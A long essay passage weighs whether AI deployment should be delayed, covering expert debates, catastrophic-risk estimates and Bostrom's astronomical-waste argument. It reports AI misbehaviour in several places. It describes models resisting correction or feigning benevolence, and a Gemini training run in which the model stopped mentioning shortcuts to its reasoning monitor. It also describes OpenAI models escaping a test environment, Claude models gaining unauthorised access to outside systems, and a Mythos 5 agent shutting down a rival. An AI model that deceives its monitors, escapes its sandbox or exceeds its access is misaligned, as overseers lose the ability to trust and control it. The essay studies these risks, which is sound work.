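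The same project contained a less conspicuous error. The code worked, but the raters rewarded something slightly different from what the researchers wanted. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that when the researchers trained models to summarise articles, the raters preferred sentences copied whole from the original, so the models learned to copy. The raters even preferred the model's summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying because it was a quick way to check accuracy.

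### Why an error might be permanent

A mistake is unrecoverable only if the usual remedy, switching the system off and repairing it, fails. People who fear this give three reasons it might happen.

The system may resist correction. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an AI could do this without malice, because it will usually achieve less of its goal if people destroy it or give it another goal. In their analogy, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. This is reassuring if the AI's values are good, but an AI with bad values would have the same reason to resist changing them. It might also pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough not to need to.

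Another is that the system may gain capability quickly. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the first AI with humanlike research ability might reach superintelligence faster than people could develop adequate safety measures, partly because there might by then be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. The runaway self-improvement that Singularitarians expected might fade, though, since the easiest improvements come first. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, wrote that even a rise lasting two years would support his argument that a single misstep could be fatal.

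The third reason is that the dangerous system may differ from anything its developers have tested. They can observe how an AI behaves when it can't escape human control, but they can't safely test how it would behave if it could. Shah and colleagues add that people find it harder to supervise a system the further its abilities exceed their own.

The argument depends on these reasons in combination. A weak system that resists shutdown is a minor problem. Engineers can repair a powerful system that accepts correction if they notice the fault before the system does something irreversible, and they have more chances to notice if capability rises slowly. The serious case is a system capable enough to resist successfully, with a fault that did not appear while people could still overrule it.

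No such system exists yet, as far as anyone knows. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But many now carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision, and AI has begun to speed up AI research.

### Whether imperfect designs are usually fatal

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on Friendly AI, helped to fund OpenCog, an AGI project run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. When Goertzel wrote about OpenCog in 2010, commenters told him that building an AGI without a proof of friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. He answered in an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*.

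Goertzel could not find a clear statement of the argument against him, so he wrote one with four premises. The first is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. The second is that human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into not respecting them. The third is that an AGI at a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, and the fourth is that the result will probably be fatal if its design isn't provably friendly. He thought the first was reasonably plausible and rejected the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over history and seemed robust to him. He expected AI to become obviously as intelligent as a clever human before any runaway improvement, and to get there somewhat gradually. He did not think anyone could yet estimate the chance that an apparently friendly AI would then turn out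 badly.

He also doubted that provable safety was feasible, because nobody knows how to express "safety" as a precise formula and efficient minds would probably be somewhat unpredictable. He preferred to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics and intelligence, and then decide what to do. He wrote that refusing to build AGI because of speculative fears would amount to killing his grandmother, whom AGI might have cured.

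Yudkowsky and colleagues had a partial reply. Values must change to improve, but the fact that they change doesn't prove they are robust, since most random changes are not improvements. They also thought an AI could learn complicated human values by observing people and asking them questions, which is close to Goertzel's own view.

Today's systems support one of Goertzel's points, that developers don't pick minds at random. Developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing and then on human judgements, and the models learn a detailed representation of what people value. This makes a bizarre goal less likely than it looked in 2010, but not impossible, because a model can have that representation without pursuing what people value, as happened on a very small scale with the reversed sign.

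The argument for delay does not depend on the claim Goertzel attacked, that an unproven design would almost certainly kill everyone. He accepted that AGI might do so in the worst case. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent can agree with nearly everything in his essay and still want another year of testing. Goertzel himself listed a pause among the options people might choose after studying the early systems.

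### Gradual progress among many developers

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubted that one team's AI would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He expected progress to come from many small innovations across many firms that copy and trade with one another, as it has in most of economic history. In such a world no single system would be far ahead, and people and machines of similar ability could contain a faulty one.

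Yudkowsky allowed that the AI's rise might take two years. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. Other commenters disagreed about whether such a project could stay secret. One cited Apple and hedge funds, and another asked what would happen if an insider threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's goals.

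So far the industry looks more like the one Hanson describes. Several companies have models of roughly similar ability, and outsiders can study each model soon after its release. This weakens the case for a sudden, hidden catastrophe. But companies also use models internally before releasing them, and if a widely deployed model has a flaw, all its copies may fail in the same circumstances. Rival companies also use similar training methods, so their models may share some flaws, which would make one company's AI less useful for containing another's. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against errors peculiar to one developer.

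### Tools instead of agents

Karnofsky, who was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the Singularity Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool reports the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, he thought AGI would probably work as a tool by default, and that people could use it to do safety research and test ideas before building any agent.

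He also put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that an all-powerful agent was friendly. His reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback. His estimate is much higher than most advocates of delay assume, and it implies that a delay spent only on theory would achieve little.

Yudkowsky had already argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to search for an answer. Karnofsky found this argument too vague to count against ordinary software that works well as a tool. He also considered that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals, and thought anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed.

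Early chatbots fit Karnofsky's description fairly well. Then developers connected them to web browsers and command lines and let them act, because customers would rather have a program fixed than be told how to fix it. Karnofsky was right that advising and acting are separable steps, but this also made it easy to add the second. Developers did so through ordinary product development, without malice or exceptional greed. A company can still require a person to approve every action, but the agent then loses much of the speed that makes it worth buying.

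Training has also blurred his distinction. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, because a tool doesn't want anything. But if developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, it may learn to produce answers that merely look good, as the summarising models did when they copied sentences for hurried raters. This can happen even to a system that only answers questions. A tool is still safer in one important respect, because a person can reject its advice.

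### Fixing mistakes as they appear

Shah and colleagues' approach to making AGI safe relies on trial and error. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that capabilities will not make large jumps while computing power and research effort increase gradually. If so, each model will resemble the last one closely enough for developers to discover wrong assumptions before they become disastrous. They accept that a single leap from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete would very probably cause a major unforeseen problem.

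Wide deployment makes this view more plausible than it was in 2010, because hundreds of millions of users now find faults that no laboratory would have thought to look for. But the method removes only the faults people find. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model against a monitor that detects bad behaviour, the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up. The record of successful repairs also comes from systems too weak to do anything irreversible, so it is better evidence of how well developers find faults than of what happens when they miss one.

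Suppose that one new model in five has a serious flaw and that testing catches nine flaws in ten. Then 2 per cent of models are released with a serious flaw. This is tolerable while developers can recover from the flaws. But once models are powerful enough for a missed flaw to be fatal, ten launches carry a total risk of about 18 per cent. If more time for testing raised the share of flaws caught to 99 in 100, the total would fall to about 2 per cent.

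It is uncertain how much time developers would have between steps. Shah and colleagues say that progress is continuous relative to the inputs to AI research, not calendar time. If AI systems do most of the research, several small steps might happen within a few weeks, and developers might still be investigating a fault in one model when the model two generations later was ready. A delay between steps would give them time to finish investigating.

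## How likely such an error is

No catastrophic AI error has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability of one by counting past cases. Estimates must rely on the record of mistakes in other dangerous work and in today's AI, and on a good deal of expert guesswork.

### Two calculations at Los Alamos

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe and other physicists calculated that the gas would always lose energy faster. The Manhattan Project exploded the first bomb in July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, and the atmosphere did not ignite, as they had predicted.

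Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in an August 1946 report, a year after the test. They concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely at any temperature, but added that the argument was complex and that "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

Scientists from the same laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands in March 1954. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had treated one of them, lithium-7, as inert. In the explosion it broke up and supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the designers understood the underlying theory and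 knew how much was at stake, but their model left out the lithium-7 reaction.

Toby Ord remarked in *The Precipice* (2020) that Los Alamos got one of these two calculations right and the other wrong. Two cases are too few to give an error rate. The Trinity physicists also had the easier task, since they only needed to show that losses exceeded gains, while the designers of Castle Bravo had to predict a quantity. Still, Castle Bravo is evidence that excellent scientists with strong reason to be careful can overlook a mechanism and not suspect it until the explosion.

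### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. To get the probability of disaster itself, Ord and colleagues add the cases in which it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a million, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk of disaster if it is flawed is 10 per cent. The first term is about one in a million, and the second is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the physicists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

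The chance that the physicists made an error is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions also leave out flaws that nobody notices.

The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven had a flaw that experts missed for years. Some people feared the machine might create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw. The analysis relied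 on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to observe it if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and found an even lower risk.

A flawed safety argument need not mean that the activity is dangerous, and a lot depends on P(disaster | flawed), which is the hardest term to estimate. But the Brookhaven case does show why very small probability estimates deserve little trust. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would make a disastrous black hole. No human argument is nearly reliable enough to justify a figure that small.

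When applied to AI, the formula mainly changes extreme estimates. Somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent can almost ignore the formula. Somebody who puts the risk at one in a million, but admits a 5 per cent chance that their reasoning is flawed and a 5 per cent risk if it is, should raise their estimate to about one in 400. The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies that doom is 99 per cent likely, but has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 20 per cent, the overall risk is about 91 per cent.

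A sceptic can reply that the risk would be tiny even if their argument failed. Ord and colleagues note that we can't prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nobody can think of a plausible way it would. People have described in some detail how AI might cause a catastrophe, and they disagree about how plausible those scenarios are.

### Recent errors at AI laboratories

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, sometimes when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

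In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the launch. As with the reversed sign of 2019, the output was fluent, so nothing looked broken.

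Google's error concerned the reasoning that a model writes while it works on a problem, which researchers read to check whether the model is misbehaving. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered this reasoning as well. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

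The shortcuts apparently became more common. Signs of shortcut-taking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If those signs are a fair guide, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. A researcher who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The run was small and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

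Some errors have occurred in the testing itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and reached outside platforms on the open internet. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* mentions this incident among the reasons for new industry commitments. At Anthropic, a misconfiguration connected some security tests to the real internet, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

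Anthropic's first search for these incidents also missed one. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it scanned about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, where the company found a fourth incident in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. A developer that searches its own records thoroughly can evidently find a good deal, but the fourth incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

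### From recoverable errors to fatal ones

The probability of a catastrophic error in one launch is roughly the chance that a serious fault gets past the developer, multiplied by the chance that such a fault is fatal. The errors of 2025 and 2026 are evidence about the first chance. They happened at leading companies that had safety staff and wanted to avoid embarrassment, and several got through because a test or monitor did not measure what people thought it did. There is little reason to expect such mistakes to stop as models become more capable.

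They provide almost no evidence about the second number, since these models were too weak to resist repair. Suppose serious faults get through in one launch out of 50. If half of these faults would be fatal in a superintelligence, each launch carries a one in 100 risk of catastrophe. If only one in a thousand would be, the risk is one in 50,000. People who agree completely about the record at OpenAI and Google could accept either estimate.

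The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each launch had a 3 per cent chance of ending in disaster, 100 launches in a row would still go well about 5 per cent of the time. So 100 launches without a disaster would not be enough to confidently rule out a 2 per cent risk per launch. This reasoning also assumes that the next model will resemble the earlier ones. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about colliders applies here too, because people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived.

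Small errors still matter. If a company repeatedly discovers faults late, or discovers that its monitoring missed them, its estimate of the remaining faults was probably too low. Finding faults quickly and explaining their causes offers some reassurance. In either case, the company cannot calculate a probability of extinction from the number of faults it has repaired.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

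Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues directly that the company's present models are safe, through a chain of eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that shows up across all kinds of situations and that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests.

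If four independent arguments each had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But the arguments may share a weakness. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could undermine both the test results and the experience with earlier models. If there were a 5 per cent chance that one such flaw defeated all four arguments, adding a fifth with the same flaw would not reduce that chance. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had raised this worry about Claude Opus 4.6, and added that since some minor misbehaviour had escaped notice, there might be more.

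Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards or on alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

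The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. These conditions would tend to favour the company, so the reviewers' criticisms are stronger evidence than their agreement.

METR's reason for agreeing matters a great deal to whether delay is justified. A more capable model may still be safe if it is aligned, but if models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens with every improvement. Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, as the Japanese outlet ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. ITmedia also described a test in which several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace and one, running on the Mythos 5 model, shut down a rival.

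METR has taken much the same position on another danger, that AI will speed up AI research until nobody can keep up with it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from this was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report too weak to establish it. In November, with much greater access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

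A rating of "low" in these reviews is a considered judgement about particular models over a short period. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. She thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

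### What experts estimate

For much more capable systems, the available numbers come mostly from asking people. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and they reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey included three versions of a question, each answered by a different group, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the definition of existential catastrophe used here.

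| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The question about inability to control AI is the closest to developer error, since the other two also cover misuse. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, yet its median was twice as high. The researchers probably had no settled probability in mind and reacted to the wording.

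There are other reasons to treat the survey with caution. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and those who find the subject important may have been more willing to answer. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2116. The survey is also three years old, and was done before AI could do a working day's programming without help.

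People with a proven record of forecasting gave much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well at predicting political and economic events, and 80 experts, many of whom studied existential risks. They exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reported that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the AI experts. The study counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

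The superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolve within a few years and concern fairly ordinary events. They did badly on AI progress. Their median date for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. Expecting slow progress would naturally lower an estimate of the risk by 2100. But the institute later found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their concern about extinction, so the error doesn't show that the worried experts were right.

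Even the format of the question can change the answer greatly. When the institute asked members of the public for a percentage, the typical answer was a few per cent. It asked others for odds of "one in" some number and gave them examples of rare events for comparison, and their typical answer was well under one in a million. People who are unsure tend to give a low round percentage, and 1 per cent feels low even though it is a very high risk of extinction.

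The newest figures come from people inside the companies, such as the estimate of more than 10 per cent by Anthropic's head of alignment. These people know about unreleased models and recent accidents. But they have also chosen careers that make most sense if AI will matter a great deal, and their employers have commercial reasons to make the technology look both powerful and safe. It is hard to say whether these influences raise or lower their estimates overall.

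None of these figures is the *p* for a single launch, because the surveys combine everything that might happen over decades, including launches by many developers. The figures also don't show how much of the risk extra work could remove.

### How sceptics reach very low figures

People's estimates of the overall risk can differ a hundredfold without differing wildly on any one step. In a report first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the danger of AI that seeks power into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, given the ones before it. He put 65 per cent on people being able to build sufficiently capable AI agents, 80 per cent on their having strong incentives to do so, and 40 per cent on aligned systems being much harder to build than superficially attractive misaligned ones. He then gave 65 per cent to such misaligned systems seeking power in harmful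 ways, 40 per cent to their disempowering all of humanity, and 95 per cent to this being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six estimates gives an overall risk of about 5 per cent.

A sceptic who halved four of these numbers would get about 0.3 per cent. Someone in 2026 who thought the first step was nearly certain and kept the other numbers would get about 8 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate above 10 per cent. Dividing an event into steps helps people see where they disagree, but it can make the total too low if they forget that the steps tend to be correlated. If alignment proves very hard, for example, more systems would also seek power.

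A study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024 brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about two months. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent, and discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The disagreement apparently didn't come from misunderstanding. The two groups had broadly similar expectations for the next few years, so events before 2030 seemed unlikely to resolve it. The sceptics thought a very bad outcome was much more likely over the next thousand years than by 2100.

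They gave such low figures partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive more slowly and spread through the economy gradually. They also thought that even a very capable system would have extreme difficulty killing everyone, including people in remote places. They considered extinction within a century an extraordinary claim that needed more support than a chain of plausible arguments. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has called extinction from AI less likely than extinction from an asteroid. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that engineers will build in limits on what systems may do.

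It now looks doubtful that advanced AI will arrive slowly. The difficulty of killing everyone is a better reason to think a catastrophic error unlikely, though it matters less for existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. LeCun is confident in built-in limits, but he assumes that engineers will implement them correctly, which is the point in dispute.

Other critics reject the numbers altogether. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that a forecaster needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Forecasters of AI risk have neither, they say, so their estimates are guesses. This is a fair criticism of anyone who would calculate the best launch date from a survey median, but it applies equally to an estimate of 0.1 per cent and one of 10 per cent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023)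 compares the situation with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against launching in 1986. Going ahead is also a choice, so people who have to decide must use rough expert judgement.

Many sceptics also expect incidents to frighten companies and governments enough that somebody acts before the danger becomes extreme. Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after the recent incidents. But a forecaster who gives a low probability for this reason has already assumed some caution, possibly including delay. If developers then cite that probability as a reason to keep going, they remove some of the caution it assumed.

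## Why a small risk could outweigh a long delay

A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent may still have reason to wait, because on the total view the loss from a catastrophe could be millions of times the loss from a few years' delay.

The harm from a delay depends on its length and falls mostly on the people alive during it. If a superintelligence that can cure most diseases arrives ten years late, many people it would have saved will die in the meantime. People born a thousand years later will probably be no worse off, since medicine will have advanced about as far as it can either way. But if a faulty system kills everyone, no later generations will be born.

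This difference is large even if humanity never leaves Earth. Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that a typical species lasts about a million years, that ours has existed for about 300,000 years, and that Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion. A ten-year delay is one 100-millionth of that remaining time. If our descendants settled around younger or longer-lived stars, they might survive at least a thousand times as long.

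### Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*

The 2003 paper that made this argument famous starts with a reason to hurry. Bostrom observed that stars are giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, and he tried to estimate how many lives are lost because humanity hasn't yet colonised space.

Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. On one estimate, advanced nanotechnology could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ a second, so one star could run 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each of them lived for a century, there would be 10³⁸ lives per century. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay in colonisation means roughly 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which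 Bostrom gives as about 10²⁹.

For readers who doubt that a simulated person would be a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ordinary human bodies. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ lives, over a thousand times the present population of Earth. Another researcher had estimated a far higher loss of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but Bostrom did not use that figure because he thought it unsafe to assume that a civilisation could put all the available energy to use.

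These numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly important. Bringing colonisation forward by one second would add more lives than any charity could save. Bostrom pointed out that this can matter to people who aren't utilitarians, because the same reasoning applies to friendship, knowledge or beauty if more of them is better and it doesn't matter when they exist.

Bostrom then reversed the conclusion by including the chance that colonisation never happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the total while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, and he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A utilitarian who holds the total view could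 therefore follow the simpler rule "Minimize existential risk!"

In Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" means the value lost through delay, though people now often use the term for the much larger loss from human extinction. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on astronomical waste gives a rough comparison. Ten years of delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, whereas a 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth of it in expectation. On those figures, the expected loss from even the sceptic's 0.1 per cent risk is a million times the loss from delay.

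### The break-even delay

A short derivation shows where Bostrom's 10 million years comes from. Suppose that civilisation could last until a fixed date *T* years from now, that every year after a successful launch is equally valuable, and that a failed launch leaves nothing of value. Let *S* be the chance of success if a developer launches now, which is 1 − *p* in the earlier notation. The expected value of launching now is then *S* × *T* good years. If the developer waits *D* years, the chance of success rises by Δ, but only *T* − *D* years remain. Waiting is better when

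(*S* + Δ) × (*T* − *D*) > *S* × *T*,

which rearranges to

*D* < Δ*T* / (*S* + Δ).

If the future lasts a billion years and delay raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.91, the limit is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 / 0.91, or about 11 million years. The limit is proportional to the length of the future and nearly proportional to the gain in safety.

| Length of the future | Longest delay worth a rise from 90% to 91% | Longest delay worth a rise from 90% to 90.1% |
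|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 11 million years | 1.1 million years |
| 1 million years | 11,000 years | 1,100 years |
| 10,000 years | 110 years | 11 years |
| 1,000 years | 11 years | 13 months |
| 100 years | 13 months | 6 weeks |

The delays people propose are far shorter than 11 million years, so they can be justified even if the future is much shorter than a billion years. A five-year delay that adds one percentage point of safety is worthwhile if civilisation could otherwise last more than about 455 years. Someone can accept this without believing that people will ever settle another planet, let alone simulate 10³⁸ minds.

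The conclusion fails for someone who thinks civilisation will end within a century or so even if AI goes well, since reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify little more than a year's delay. It can also fail if the delay barely reduces the risk. A ten-year delay that improved the odds by one in a million would be justified only if civilisation could last about 9 million years, which is longer than most species last.

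Each percentage point added to the chance of success justifies a longer delay when that chance is lower to begin with. If it is only 10 per cent, raising it to 11 per cent justifies a delay of up to 91 million years in a billion-year future, because each year of waiting gives up a year that people would probably never have had. The formula also slightly understates the case for delay, since it leaves out the value of the lives people lead while they wait.

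### Galaxies moving out of reach

A civilisation that starts later can reach less of the universe, which the derivation so far has not taken into account. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are passing beyond the range of anything that could leave Earth, even at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that we could still in principle reach or affect about 20 billion galaxies, and that we permanently lose about three of them each year.

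Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. But the region within reach shrinks by only about one part in 5 billion a year, so a million years of delay would lose about 0.02 per cent of it and 50 million years about 1 per cent. A year's delay would therefore make up for this loss if it improved the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. Spacecraft limited to a few per cent of the speed of light could reach fewer galaxies, but they would lose about the same share of them each year.

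Correcting for receding galaxies makes little difference to the break-even delay, which falls from 11 million years to about 9 million. In a billion-year future, each year of delay loses one part in a billion of the time available, and the receding galaxies add a further loss one-fifth as large.

For much longer futures, the galaxies lost to a delay matter more than the lost time. Small stars can burn for trillions of years. If civilisation lasted a trillion years, the simple formula would justify an 11-billion-year delay to reduce the risk by one percentage point, but by then most of the galaxies now within reach would be out of reach. Accounting for this loss limits the delay to about 55 million years. A longer future therefore does not justify ever longer delays, although the limit is still far beyond any delay people are considering.

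The starlight that Bostrom described as going to waste may matter even less. Ord calculates that stars will radiate away less than 0.1 per cent of their mass, while matter falling into a black hole can give off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A civilisation able to use black holes this way would lose little from the starlight that escaped before it arrived. Computers might also run far more efficiently once the universe had cooled, in which case a patient civilisation would save most of its energy for hundreds of billions of years anyway.

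These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion has a constant density. If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, there might be no fixed limit to how many galaxies people could reach, and people would lose less by delaying. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and people would have less time. Ord notes that current measurements fit the standard model but do not rule out these alternatives.

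### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the date of civilisation's end as fixed, so each year of waiting uses up a year of the good future. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), shows how much this assumption matters. If the ageing of the Sun ends civilisation, the date is the same however quickly people develop new technology. But if some later invention destroys humanity, delaying all progress by a year also postpones the end by a year, and people gain an extra year at today's standard of living. Ord compares hurrying in that case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

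If the end date moves in this way, a delay doesn't reduce the total, so any gain in safety would justify it. However, Ord's example shifts every kind of progress together. Delaying AI alone might not change when a later disaster happens, or might make the disaster happen sooner if AI would have helped to prevent it.

The calculation also gives a year of happiness the same weight whether in 2030 or in the year 3 million. Even slight discounting would overturn the result. If each year's welfare counts 1 per cent less than the previous year's, one percentage point of safety justifies at most 13 months of delay, however long the future lasts. At 0.1 per cent, it justifies about 11 years. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since future people may be richer and get less from each extra dollar, but those reasons do not apply to welfare itself. Ord adds that in experiments, people choosing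 between benefits to others, such as their own children or later generations, are roughly indifferent to timing.

Bostrom's argument also depends on value adding up, so that twice as many good lives are twice as good. If lives beyond the first trillion added nothing, a few years' delay would still hardly affect whether civilisation reached a trillion, but the loss from a catastrophe would be limited, and deaths during the delay would matter more by comparison. For the argument to work, only some significant part of what matters has to keep adding up.

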